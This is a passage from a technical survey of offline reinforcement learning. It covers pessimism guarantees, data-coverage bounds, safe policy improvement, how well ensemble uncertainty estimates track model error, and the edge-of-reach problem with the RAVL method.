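MOPO's theorem takes the model's error as given. Other theorems start from the dataset and show how much data a pessimistic agent needs. Their main result is that the data need to cover just one good policy, whereas most earlier theory required them to cover every policy.

In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) study tasks with a fixed number of steps. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each step it estimates every action's reward plus the value of the next state, subtracts a penalty, and takes the action with the highest result. With high probability, the penalty must be at least as large as the estimate's error for all states, actions and steps at once. They prove that, under this condition, the resulting policy's loss compared with the best possible policy is at most twice the sum of the penalties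 along the best policy's path.

Only penalties along the best path appear in the bound. In a task with a limited number of states and no randomness in what follows an action, the penalty for an action shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is how often it appears in the data at that step. Quadrupling the records along the best path therefore halves the bound, and the number of records for actions off that path doesn't affect it. Jin and colleagues call this an oracle property because the algorithm does about as well as if it had been told which records mattered.

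This works because the penalty removes one of two sources of loss, the tendency to pick actions whose estimates are too high by chance, as in the example of the ten untried actions. Jin and colleagues call this spurious correlation. Once every estimate is too low, no action can be chosen because it was overestimated by chance. The other source of loss is a lack of data about the best policy, which no algorithm can make up for.

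*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) shows the difference a penalty makes in a problem with a single state. The best action always gives a reward of 0.5, and a worse action gives 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing. If 499 of 500 records are of the best action and the single record of the other happens to be a 1, an agent that compares averages takes the worse action. The paper subtracts a penalty of √(log(2 × actions/δ)/(2n)) from each average, where n is the number of records of that action and δ is the accepted chance of error, set to one over the total number of records. The penalties are 0.09 for the best action and 1.95 for the worse one, giving pessimistic values of 0.41 and −0.95, so the agent takes the best action. It could take the worse one only if at least 11 of the 500 records were of it. With exactly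 11, every one would have to be a 1, which has a chance of about one in four million.

More data of the same kind doesn't guarantee good performance from an agent that picks the action with the highest average reward in its data. For any number of records from 500 upwards, Rashidinejad and colleagues construct a problem in which the best action makes up at least 91% of the data, but the agent still earns almost 0.3 less on average than it would by taking that action.

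The guarantees depend on how well the data cover a policy, which is measured by a number C. C is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between how often the policy visits a state and action and how often that pair appears in the data. If the data come from the policy itself, C is 1. If the policy spends 10% of its time on a state and action that make up 0.5% of the data, C is at least 20. In the single-state problem, the loss against the best action is roughly √(C/N) for N records, ignoring logarithmic factors. The same analysis works for any action the data cover, so the agent is guaranteed to come close to the best well-covered action even if the data hardly cover the best action overall.

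Tasks with many steps can require very large amounts of data. Suppose there are 100 states, C is 2, gamma is 0.99 and the designer will accept a loss of 10 on a scale of 100. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Rashidinejad and colleagues' guarantee needs about 20 billion records. They also prove a lower bound: with the same numbers, no method can always succeed with fewer than about a million records. The two figures differ because they depend on different powers of 1/(1 − gamma).

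Pessimism isn't always the best use of the data. If the best action makes up at least 91% of the records in the single-state problem, an agent can take the most common action. With 20 records, its expected loss is at most about 0.00002, while the formula for pessimism gives about 0.23. But this method fails completely when the best action is in the minority. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no setting of their penalty is best in both situations. With two or more states and decisions that don't affect later states, the conflict disappears, and pessimism is nearly optimal for any C. They conjecture the same is true of longer tasks.

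### When no method can succeed

Jin and colleagues study problems in which the rewards and the chances of reaching each next state are linear functions of d known features, numbers that describe a state and an action. They prove that for every algorithm, there is such a problem and a dataset on which the algorithm's loss is at least a constant times the summed uncertainty along the best policy's path. The loss of their own algorithm is within a factor of this lower bound, and the factor grows with d and H. A designer who wants a much stronger worst-case guarantee therefore has to collect more data or know more about the problem.

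Good features cannot always replace data about the states themselves. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) prove this in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, assuming that the values of every policy are linear functions of d known features and that the data cover all the features as evenly as possible. With a single step, ordinary linear regression would then give accurate estimates from a moderate amount of data. With H steps, any algorithm needs on the order of (d/2)^H records just to estimate how good a given policy is. For 20 features, that is 10 billion records with 10 steps and 10²⁰ with 20 steps.

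The hard problems have only two actions and roughly d × H states. If the data included every state and action reasonably often, counting would be enough to solve them. The data must therefore leave out some states that matter, while still covering the features that describe those states. Estimating the missing values from the features introduces a small error, and bootstrapping multiplies it at each step.

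The same limit applies to finding a good policy. Suppose the agent can choose at the start between a guaranteed reward of 0.5 and entering one of the hard problems. To choose well, it has to determine whether the hard problem is worth more than 0.5.

The limit doesn't contradict Jin and colleagues' guarantee, which relies on the much stronger assumption that the transitions, as well as the values, are linear in the features. Wang, Foster and Kakade write that the limit can be avoided with either a stronger condition of this kind or data close to what the policy itself would produce. Policy constraints are meant to achieve the latter. Neural networks also estimate values from features, but they learn those features, and usually nobody can check whether the features meet the stronger condition. A dataset that looks varied may therefore still leave a long task unsolvable.

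### Falling back on the behaviour policy

A designer who already has a working policy may care mainly about not making it worse. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) offers a guarantee of this kind. Its method, SPIBB, counts how often each action appears in each state in the data. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy takes that action in that state exactly as often as the behaviour policy did, and can redistribute only the remaining probability.

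Suppose the behaviour policy takes four actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, the data contain 100 visits to the state, and the threshold is 20. The third and fourth actions have about 15 and 5 records, so they keep their probabilities of 0.15 and 0.05. The remaining probability of 0.8 goes to whichever of the first two actions has the higher Q-value. An overestimated Q-value for the fourth action can't lead the agent to take it more often.

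Laroche and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the new policy is at most slightly worse than the behaviour policy. The allowed shortfall shrinks as the threshold rises and as the predicted improvement in the fitted model grows. A threshold of zero would remove the protection, and a very high one would leave the behaviour policy unchanged. SPIBB needs the behaviour policy's probabilities, which a designer has if the old policy was a program but usually lacks if doctors made the decisions.

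The threshold that theory requires is far above the ones researchers use. Laroche and colleagues start from an earlier result that gives the number of records needed for every state and action before an agent can safely optimize without restrictions. Their first test was a 5 × 5 grid with four actions and a gamma of 0.95. To keep the shortfall to at most 10% of the largest possible return, with 95% confidence, the formula requires about 8 million records for each of the 100 combinations of state and action. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), a follow-up, used a threshold of 10 records in its experiments because that seemed the best compromise. At that threshold, the theorem allows a shortfall larger than any policy could have.

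The evidence that SPIBB is safe in practice therefore comes mainly from experiments. Laroche and colleagues generated a new dataset and trained a new policy on it 100,000 times, then measured the average return over all runs and over the worst 1%. They report that SPIBB beat existing methods on both measures. A looser variant is allowed to take rare actions less often than the behaviour policy did, but never more often. In the example above, it could drop the third and fourth actions if they looked bad. This variant has no proof of safety, but in their tests it was safer than the original and did better in most settings.

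### The worst case and the average

Jin and colleagues show that pessimism is close to the best possible in the worst case. Theorists have since questioned whether the worst case is the right standard. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* treats most of the cautious methods as ways of doing well in the worst model consistent with the data, and examines a Bayesian alternative. In that approach, the agent spreads its belief over many possible models and maximizes its average return across them, using its memory of what has happened so far to work out which one it is in.

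The paper's example has two actions. The first gives a reward of 1 half the time, and it is the only action in the dataset. Models in an ensemble trained on this dataset disagree about ten times as much on the second action as on the first. With a large enough penalty, the agent always takes the first action, however good the second is. The Bayesian agent tries the second action a few times and then settles on the better one. It does slightly worse than the cautious agent if the second action is bad, and much better if it is good. If the second action's chance of giving a reward of 1 were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, an agent that knew which action was better would average 0.625 per step, compared with 0.5 for the cautious agent. The paper also proves that the Bayesian approach does better by some margin on such one-sided datasets.

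The Bayesian agent has no guaranteed minimum return, and it gains its advantage by experimenting after deployment. That is reasonable for a recommendation system, but a hospital that chose offline learning to avoid experiments on patients would have little use for it. Its average return also depends on its initial beliefs, which the data can't confirm for actions nobody has taken.

### Safety proved in a model

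These theorems matter to anyone who wants to prove that an AI system is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) argues that, above some threshold of risk or capability, developers should have to show evidence that justifies high confidence in a system's safety. One way to get such evidence is to prove that a policy is safe in a model of the world, but this leaves open what the proof implies about the world itself.

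The telescoping lemma gives a partial answer. Suppose someone has proved that a policy never enters a forbidden state in the model during a task of 1,000 steps. The lemma applies to the probability of entering such a state as well as to the return. Since a probability lies between 0 and 1, one wrong prediction can change it by at most the total variation distance between the predicted and real distributions of the next state. The real probability is therefore at most the sum of these errors over the 1,000 steps. With an error of 0.0005 per step, the bound is 50%. A bound of 1% would require an average error of at most 0.00001 per step. We would still have to show how accurate the model is where the policy goes, which is the assumption about u again.

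An uncertainty penalty helps by leading the agent to choose policies whose path the model can predict well. But even with the penalty, a proof about the model is not a proof about the world, for three reasons besides the doubts about u.

The theorems for MOPO and for pessimistic agents give lower bounds on the expected return. An agent guaranteed an expected return of at least 99 out of 100 could earn 99 in every run, or it could earn 100 in 99% of runs and have the other 1% end in a disaster that earns nothing. Limiting the risk of disaster requires bounding its probability directly, as in the calculation above, or giving it a large negative reward. The second option widens the range of values, which raises lambda and weakens the bound for the same model error.

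A gradual penalty also permits brief excursions outside the data. A step about which the model has no information has a u of 1. With the theoretical lambda, the penalty for that step is 99, so the agent would almost never take it. With a lambda of 1, the penalty is only 1, and the agent takes the step for any larger gain. A proof of safety may not hold during such an excursion, and one step can be enough to cause harm. MOReL's cut-off ends the simulation at such a step, but it can't prevent chance events in the real environment from leading the agent to an unfamiliar state.

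Finally, the guarantees assume that the environment hasn't changed since the data were collected. Jin and colleagues formalize this as compliance, which requires the recorded rewards and next states to come from the same process in which the policy will act. Compliance places few limits on how the actions were chosen, and even allows an adversary to have chosen them. But it fails if a robot's joints have worn, or if a hospital has started to admit patients who differ from earlier ones in ways the records don't show.

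It can also fail when nothing has changed. Suppose doctors gave a strong drug mostly to patients who looked very ill, and nobody recorded how ill they looked. The drug then looks worse in the data than it would be if an agent gave it to patients regardless of how ill they looked. More records of the same kind wouldn't correct this, and the models in an ensemble would agree on the wrong answer.

The telescoping lemma also bounds how much return an agent can lose when the environment changes. Suppose that, after the data were collected, the environment changed so that the next state is different in one step out of a thousand. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a gamma of 0.99, the return can fall by up to 9.9 out of 100, even if the model matched the old environment perfectly. An uncertainty estimate based only on the old data can't detect the change, because nothing in those data conflicts with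 the model's predictions.

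## Do the uncertainty estimates track real errors?

MOPO's guarantee holds only if the estimate u is never lower than the model's true error. A designer who has only a fixed dataset can't check this, because the errors that matter occur in situations the data don't cover. Researchers who work with simulated robots can check it by setting the simulator to a state from a rollout, applying the action the rollout took there, and measuring how far the model's prediction was from the result.

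### Ranking and calibration

An uncertainty estimate u can rank errors well without being calibrated, and vice versa. It ranks them well if steps with larger errors get larger values of u, and it is calibrated if u matches the size of the error.

Suppose a model makes errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 4 on three steps, and the uncertainty estimate u is 1, 2 and 3. These estimates rank the errors correctly but have the wrong sizes. A threshold of 2.5 would stop the rollout at the step with the large error. A proportional penalty does worse, because lambda has to be about 1.33 to cover the error of 4, and the first step is then penalized 1.33 for an error of 0.1. Now suppose u is 0.1, 4 and 0.2. The estimates are the right size on average but are matched to the wrong steps, so neither a threshold nor a choice of lambda will help.

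MOReL mainly needs uncertainty estimates that rank state-action pairs well by their error, along with a threshold in the right place. The same is true of methods that cut rollouts short or discard simulated sequences when uncertainty is high. MOPO's theorem allows u to be too high but never too low. In practice, MOPO's designer tunes lambda, the weight on u, so it doesn't matter if every u is ten times too large. But tuning can't fix errors in the size of one step's u relative to another's. The same goes for SAC-N, EDAC and PBRL, which lower each Q-value according to the spread among the critics. CQL, IQL and COMBO use no uncertainty estimate.

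Disagreement also has no common scale across tasks. *UNIQ* points out that a value of 0.5 may be high in one task and low in another. It addresses this with conformal scaling, which divides all the values by a single number and so can't improve their ranking.

### Comparing penalties with the true error

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, computed six penalties from the same kind of ensemble and compared them with the model's true error. Four of the six performed well:

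- **Largest predicted variance** is MOPO's penalty.
- **Largest disagreement** is MOReL's measure, the distance between the two mean predictions that lie furthest apart.
- **Ensemble variance** adds the average of the predicted variances to the variance of the mean predictions, so it includes both randomness and disagreement.
- **Ensemble standard deviation** is the square root of the ensemble variance.

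They ran two tests on HalfCheetah and Hopper. In the transfer test, they trained models on one D4RL dataset and measured the errors on other datasets for the same robot, collected by different policies. In the exploitation test, they trained policies in the model with no penalty and selected the five whose predicted return most exceeded their real return. They then used the simulator to replay every state and action from those policies' rollouts. The exploitation test is closer to what happens in offline learning, because training a policy in the model steers it toward the model's errors.

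The table shows the rank correlation between each penalty and the true error, with the linear correlation in brackets, both averaged over all the datasets. A rank correlation of 1 means the penalty ranks the errors in exactly the right order, and 0 means there is no relation. The linear correlation is high only if the penalty also grows in proportion to the error.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah, transfer | Hopper, transfer | HalfCheetah, exploitation | Hopper, exploitation |
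|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted variance | 0.78 (0.55) | 0.71 (0.41) | 0.58 (0.42) | 0.73 (0.48) |
| Largest disagreement | 0.79 (0.62) | 0.77 (0.57) | 0.58 (0.52) | 0.75 (0.55) |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 (0.64) | 0.79 (0.56) | 0.61 (0.52) | 0.79 (0.55) |
| Ensemble variance | 0.82 (0.67) | 0.79 (0.59) | 0.60 (0.49) | 0.77 (0.55) |

The other two penalties compare the networks' whole predicted distributions, and their rank correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.50. Lu and colleagues suggest that these comparisons are too sensitive to how well each network estimates its own distribution.

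If errors and penalties follow a roughly bell-shaped joint distribution, a rank correlation of 0.82 means that the penalty correctly orders about 81% of pairs of steps, and a correlation of 0.61 means about 72%. Guessing would get 50%. On HalfCheetah, the estimates were clearly worse on the policies that exploited the model, which are the ones a penalty has to stop. Hopper showed no such drop.

Every penalty in the table ranked errors better than it predicted their size, but the size of a penalty still matters. The ensemble variance is the square of the ensemble standard deviation, so the two rank steps almost identically. Yet when Lu and colleagues searched for the best settings, the variance never did well on Hopper but brought large gains on HalfCheetah. Squaring turns a spread three times as large into a penalty nine times as large, and whether that helps apparently depends on the task.

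The model's errors came in spikes rather than growing steadily along a rollout, and after a spike the simulated robot could return to states that the model predicted well. To test whether the penalties could detect these spikes, Lu and colleagues counted the largest 1% of errors as events. The ensemble standard deviation was higher for a randomly chosen event than for a randomly chosen ordinary step 93% of the time. But ordinary steps are 99 times as common, so averaged over possible thresholds, only about a quarter of the steps that this penalty flagged were events, compared with 1% for random flagging. A method that stops rollouts at a cut-off would therefore still have to stop many accurate ones or let some spikes through.

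The penalties were worse at detecting distance from the data than at detecting large errors. The corresponding figure was 79% for the 10% of steps furthest from any recorded example, compared with 90% for the 10% with the largest errors. An ensemble can therefore give low uncertainty estimates in states unlike any in the dataset. Lu and colleagues see this as a possible advantage where the model's predictions are accurate, since the policy can use those states, whereas a policy constraint would keep it away from them.

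They found no best ensemble size. Adding models improved the correlations in some settings and reduced them in others. For MOPO's penalty, adding models could improve the rank correlation while weakening the linear correlation. Ensemble size also changes the size of any penalty that takes a maximum over the models. For example, the largest of five draws from a normal distribution averages 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of fifteen averages 1.74, so a lambda that suits one ensemble size may not suit another. The ensemble variance and standard deviation changed much less with ensemble size.

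These simulators are deterministic, so any gap between the prediction and the result is model error. In a random environment, the ensemble variance would also be high where the model correctly predicts varied outcomes, so the correlations could be quite different.

### Replacing the estimate with the true error

If inaccurate error estimates limited MOPO's performance, giving it the true error should improve it. Yu and colleagues tested this with an "oracle" penalty equal to the distance between the model's prediction and the simulator's next state. On HalfCheetah medium-replay, MOPO's return was 6,984 with the oracle penalty, 6,406 with its own penalty, and 6,409 with no penalty. On the jumping task, its return was 3,819 with the oracle penalty and 4,017 with its own.

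The two tasks gave different results, although Yu and colleagues concluded from the small gap to the oracle that their estimate works well. On medium-replay, penalizing by the true error (the oracle) raised the return by 9%, and MOPO's estimate captured none of this gain. On the jumping task, the estimate did at least as well as the true error, possibly because the oracle measures the distance between two states, not how much the difference matters, which was Guo and colleagues' objection to reward penalties. For the same reason, the oracle is not a true upper limit on what a penalty can achieve.

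The exact form of MOPO's estimate doesn't seem to matter much either. On the jumping task, replacing the largest predicted variance with the average one changed the return from 4,141 to 4,166, averaged over three seeds.

In their later paper on COMBO, Yu and colleagues argue that uncertainty estimates are a weak point of methods like MOPO. They rescaled MOPO's estimate and the true error to between 0 and 1, then fitted a straight line relating the two on the jumping task and on the ant that has to run at an angle. The line predicted the true error poorly on both tasks. COMBO, which needs no uncertainty estimate, scored 5,309 on the jumping task and 2,777 on the ant task, while MOPO scored 4,017 and 2,531. On a third task, where a robot arm had to close a door after training on data from learning to open one, COMBO succeeded 98% of the time and MOPO 66%. Yu and colleagues suggest that inaccurate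 estimates may be the main reason for MOPO's lower results.

In the oracle experiment, MOPO used the model's true error but scored only 3,819 on the jumping task, far below COMBO's 5,309. Unless the oracle's lambda was badly chosen, even a perfect error estimate wouldn't have closed the gap, so much of COMBO's advantage on that task must come from something else. A poor straight-line fit is also stronger evidence of poor calibration than of poor ranking, and MOPO's penalty was better at ranking in Lu and colleagues' tests.

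### Why networks can agree and be wrong

The networks in an ensemble usually differ only in their random starting weights and in the order or selection of their training examples, so their disagreement measures how much a prediction depends on these random differences.

Network i's prediction can be written as the truth + b + eᵢ, where b is an error that all the networks share and eᵢ is that network's own. The truth and b cancel when one network's prediction is subtracted from another's, so the spread of the predictions depends only on the individual errors. Adding more networks gives a more precise estimate of this spread but no information about b.

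The networks can share an error because the dataset leaves out an important event, such as a robot's falls, or because its recordings are wrong, as with the positions in Tian and colleagues' Wall dataset. They can also share an error because they have the same design. If the data cover walking speeds up to 2 metres per second and the results follow a nearly straight line, all the networks may extend that line to 4 metres per second, where the real robot would trip.

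In the earlier example with three actions, the models' predictions for the unfamiliar action C ranged from 0.5 to 1.3, and a lambda above 2.2 made the agent choose the well-tested action A. Suppose instead that the five models predict 0.88, 0.89, 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92 for C, while its true value is −5. The mean is still 0.90, but the standard deviation is now only 0.014. The agent prefers A only if:

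0.50 − 0.0063 × lambda > 0.90 − 0.0141 × lambda

This requires a lambda above about 51. At that setting, the penalized value of B is 0.80 − 0.141 × 51, or about −6.4, so the agent would also reject any action on which the models disagree even moderately. Excluding C with MOReL would require a threshold below 0.04, which would also exclude B. Evaluating each action by its lowest prediction doesn't help, because the lowest prediction for C is 0.88.

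C has by far the largest error, but B's spread is ten times as large as C's, so the spread ranks B and C in the wrong order. No choice of lambda or threshold can correct this, so the designer needs evidence from outside the ensemble, such as a test of the action or a model that learns from different information, as in the round-trip check on Wall.

The members of some ensembles are even less independent. To save computation, *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* attaches five small prediction networks to one large shared network, so an error in the shared part reaches all five predictions.

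### Critics that share their training targets

Critics in an ensemble can lose their independence through bootstrapping, because each one learns from targets that contain Q-values, which may come from other critics. In SAC-N and EDAC, all the critics train towards one pessimistic target. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) shows that this common practice can turn the uncertainty penalty into a bonus.

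The two procedures compared here both score an action by the critics' mean Q-value minus the standard deviation of their Q-values. With independent targets, each critic learns from its own Q-value for the next action, and the algorithm subtracts the standard deviation only at the end. With shared targets, the algorithm also subtracts it when computing each target, and all the critics learn from that same target.

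The difference comes from the way networks generalize. Changing the value of one recorded action also changes the values of others, sometimes in the opposite direction. Suppose the critics' initial estimates have a spread of 0.2 for one action and 1 for a later action, and lowering the later action's value by 1 raises the earlier one's by 0.5.

- With shared targets, the penalty of 1 on the later action raises the earlier action's value by 0.5. The earlier action's own penalty lowers it by 0.2. The result is a bonus of 0.3 for being uncertain.
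- With independent targets, each critic passes on its own error instead of a penalty. If the critics' errors about the two actions are unrelated, the earlier action's spread is √(0.2² + 0.5²), or about 0.54. The algorithm subtracts this, and since a spread can't be negative, it can never become a bonus.

Ghasemipour and colleagues prove the general result for infinitely wide neural networks, then check it in a small simulation with linear critics. Each of the 1,000 runs used 25 random transitions, with 30 numbers describing each state and 30 describing each action. After they discarded the runs in which the values could diverge, 221 of the remaining runs had a bonus for at least some uncertain action. The simulation shows that the problem occurs easily, but it used too few transitions for so many dimensions to show how often the problem occurs in realistic training. EDAC's high D4RL scores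 show that critics with shared targets can still perform well.

Their own algorithm, MSG, gives each critic a separate network and separate targets. It matched the best earlier methods on simpler benchmark tasks and did much better on harder ones, in which a four-legged robot must navigate a maze. They also tried ensembles that need less computation because they share parts of one network, which works well in ordinary supervised learning. These were competitive on the simpler tasks but failed on the harder ones.

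### What other estimates detect

Other ways of estimating uncertainty respond to different things, so they miss different errors.

| Estimate | When it is high | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | Predictions depend on the networks' random differences | Errors that all the networks share |
| Density model, or distance to the nearest example | The dataset has few similar states and actions | Errors where data are plentiful but wrong |
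| Random network distillation | The input is unlike the training inputs | Errors where data are plentiful but wrong |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Predictions change when parts of the network are off | Errors that remain whichever parts are off |
| Gaussian process | The input is far from the data, given an assumed degree of smoothness | Sudden changes that the assumption rules out |

A density model estimates how common a state and action are in the data. DURL's extra network does something similar to exempt common actions from the penalty. Random network distillation gets a comparable signal without estimating probabilities. It trains one network to copy the outputs of another with fixed random weights. Those outputs are unrelated to the task, so the copy is accurate only for inputs similar to those it trained on.

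Both methods measure how familiar a state or action is, not how large the dynamics model's error is. They would flag an unfamiliar state even if the model predicted it perfectly. They wouldn't flag the Wall dataset's wrong positions, because the data contain many examples of them. But they would flag action C in the shared-error example if it were rare in the data, however closely the five models agreed.

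Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. It repeats the same prediction several times with different random units switched off, and uses the variance of the results as the uncertainty. In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, this variance depended heavily on the dropout rate, the share of units switched off. With the same dataset, the variance two steps into a forecast was about 0.08 at a dropout rate of 10%, 0.18 at 40% and 0.38 at 80%. Any threshold or lambda would therefore have to change with the dropout rate. The ensemble also gave more accurate forecasts for the same computation.

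Bayesian methods start from a probability distribution over possible environments and update it with the data. The spread of an action's value across those environments then measures uncertainty in the return, so it is small if the environments differ only in ways that don't affect the return. *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) shows that earlier methods of this kind overstated the spread. In a toy problem with four equally likely environments, an earlier method gave a variance of 21.3, when the true variance was 15.7. Luis and colleagues derive a formula that gives the exact variance if the agent never revisits a state and learning about one state gives it no information about others. They designed it for agents that explore, but an offline agent with an overstated variance would be more cautious than necessary.

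Even when a Bayesian method computes the variance exactly, the variance can be small while the predicted value is badly wrong, if none of the environments the method considers possible resembles the real one. An ensemble makes the same mistake when its members all agree on a wrong value.

### Policies trained against an estimate

A penalty changes which errors the policy encounters. Suppose the model greatly overstates the reward of 100 out of 10,000 actions, and u is high for 95 of them. A policy trained without a penalty might choose any of the 100, while one trained with the penalty avoids those 95 but might still choose any of the other five. The estimate then misses every error the penalized policy is likely to make, even though it identifies 95% of the model's large errors.

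This limits what Lu and colleagues' exploitation test can show. Their policies exploited the dynamics model but were trained without a penalty, so nothing in training favored errors that the estimate misses. The correlations could be lower for a policy trained with the penalty.

The evidence from penalized agents is mixed. Kidambi and colleagues' policies apparently found no large errors that MOReL's detector missed, but Tian and colleagues' planner did worse with more search, even when it used the round-trip check.

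Physical robots provide a stricter test because simulators leave out some sources of error. According to *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, Li, Krause and Hutter reported in 2025 that a policy trained offline with an uncertainty penalty could outperform the policy that collected the data on real robots. The newer paper couldn't repeat this experiment because the published code trains only online and comes without a dataset. It did test the published world model on its own simulated ANYmal-D data, where the model predicted about as badly as always guessing the average. These data differed from the model's training data, so its uncertainty estimate should have been high, but the test covered only the predictions.

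### Are ensembles good enough?

Yu and colleagues considered MOPO's uncertainty estimate accurate enough for good performance, even without a guarantee. Lu and colleagues give the most detailed support for this view. They searched for the best penalty, penalty weight (lambda), rollout length and number of models for each of 12 D4RL datasets. Their agents averaged 65.2, compared with 34.2 for MOPO with its original settings and 64.1 for COMBO. On nine of the 12 datasets, the best penalty they found was the ensemble variance or standard deviation.

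This suggests that poor settings, not uncertainty estimation itself, caused much of MOPO's disadvantage. But the comparison with COMBO isn't quite fair, because COMBO's designers chose its settings using only the offline data, while the search fitted a separate configuration to each dataset. When Lu and colleagues used the ensemble standard deviation with the same settings for every dataset, and let the algorithm adjust lambda during training, the average was 49.0. That is 43% better than MOPO, which had been tuned for each environment, but well below COMBO.

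Good results also don't prove that an uncertainty estimate is accurate. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* used ensemble disagreement to set the length of each rollout while training a world model, and matched the accuracy of a fixed 32-step schedule with about 72% fewer simulated steps. But new models trained with the rollout lengths recorded from these runs, without using uncertainty, were just as accurate. Disagreement had produced a good schedule, with short rollouts that lengthened as the model improved, but its value in any particular rollout had made no difference.

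## Do the penalties work for the reason their designers gave?

The penalties in MOPO and MOReL were meant to stop the agent from exploiting errors in its learned model. If such errors were the only problem, a more accurate model would give better results, and an agent trained in a perfect model would need no penalty. When Sims and colleagues tested this prediction, the agents mostly failed.

### Training in a perfect model

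Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model in the standard procedure with the simulator, which makes no errors. They kept everything else the same, including the short rollouts from recorded states. The penalties became zero because there was no model uncertainty to penalize. The table shows D4RL scores for MOBILE, the strongest penalty method in their comparison, and for RAVL, their own alternative.

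| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, perfect model | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
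| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |
| Average | 96.7 | 38.5 | 93.8 | 96.0 |

With a perfect model, MOBILE almost stopped working on Walker2d and on two of the three Hopper datasets. It held up only on HalfCheetah, where the medium-expert score still fell by 22%. Sims and colleagues also mixed MOPO's learned model with the true dynamics in varying proportions on Walker2d's medium-expert dataset. MOPO failed as the mixture became more accurate, although they tried lambda values from 1 to 200.

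"The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning" concludes that every method with a penalty for model uncertainty would fail in the same way if its model were perfect, because without the penalty these methods are all the same algorithm. This holds for methods that use the same short rollouts and whose penalty disappears when the model is perfect. COMBO would stay cautious even then, because its caution depends on how the rollouts differ from the data. MOPO's penalty also counts randomness, so it disappears only because the simulated robots move deterministically.

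### States that a rollout reaches too late

Suppose a corridor has squares numbered from 0, and the agent can step right or stay put. The dataset covers squares 0 to 3, and each rollout lasts two steps. From square 3, the agent can reach square 4 after one step and square 5 after two. Any rollout that reaches square 5 ends there, so the agent never acts from that square.

The algorithm still needs a value for square 5, because the target for stepping right from square 4 is r + gamma × Q(5, a′). But it corrects Q-values only for states in which a rollout took an action, so it uses the Q-value for square 5 without correcting it. Sims and colleagues call states like square 5 "edge-of-reach", meaning that some policy can reach them at the last step of a rollout but no policy can reach them earlier.

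Suppose the network happens to start with a Q-value of 10 for square 5. The only reward in the corridor is 0.05 for each step the agent stays on square 2, so staying there forever is worth 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5. From square 2, walking to square 5 appears to be worth 0.99³ × 10, or about 9.7. Although the model has predicted every step correctly, the agent gives up its only reward and walks to square 5, where there is none. More rollouts would not help, because they would all stop at the same place.

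If the starting value for square 5 had been too low, the agent would have stayed on square 2 and lost nothing. As with the ten untried actions, optimization selects overestimates. A neural network can make the problem worse. Raising the value of square 4 also tends to raise the value of square 5 next to it, which raises the next target for square 4, and Q-values can then grow without limit.

Sims and colleagues saw such growth on Walker2d when they trained agents in a learned model without a penalty, with Q-values exceeding 10 billion. With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards would have to be around 100 million per step to justify such values, but the average reward per step was 3.96 in both the learned model and the true environment. The averages were also close on a HalfCheetah dataset (4.89 in the model and 5.01 in the true environment) and a Hopper dataset (2.37 and 2.44). Because the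 model did not overestimate rewards, model exploitation can't explain the explosion in Q-values.

To test their explanation, they built a simple environment in which the agent is a point on a plane and each action moves it. Rollouts used the exact dynamics but lasted 10 steps instead of the full 30-step episode. The agent improved for about 25 rounds of training, then began to aim for places where it had never tried an action. After about 160 rounds it was reaching edge-of-reach states, and its performance collapsed. Its final policy ignored the rewards and headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state.

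Sims and colleagues then repeated the training but supplied the correct values for edge-of-reach states. This changed the values of only 0.4% of states during training, and the agent learned successfully. The result is strong evidence for their explanation because nothing else changed, but it comes from a toy problem, where the correct values can be calculated.

### RAVL

Reach-Aware Value Learning (RAVL) keeps the short rollouts but drops the penalty on the model. Like EDAC, it uses the lowest of several critics' estimates in each target. The critics disagree most on states whose value estimates were never corrected during training.

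In the corridor, suppose ten critics, the number RAVL used on most datasets, give estimates for square 5 with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5. The lowest estimate is about 2.3 on average, so walking to square 5 from square 2 now appears to be worth about 2.2, and the agent stays on square 2 for a value of 5.

Taking the minimum of the critics' estimates has a milder effect here than in model-free learning. EDAC, which is model-free, discourages actions unlike those in the dataset. In RAVL, the current policy also chooses the actions in the rollouts, so the critics are trained on them. The states that remain unfamiliar are mainly those at the end of a rollout. On HalfCheetah's medium dataset, RAVL scored 78.7 and EDAC 65.9.

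RAVL's average score was about the same with a learned model as with a perfect one. The comparison with MOBILE is slightly uneven because Sims and colleagues retuned RAVL's critics for the perfect model, whereas MOBILE's penalty is always zero there and has no settings to adjust. A designer with a perfect model could also simulate whole episodes, which is ordinary online learning. The result therefore shows that combining short rollouts with bootstrapping needs some form of caution, even when the model is perfect.

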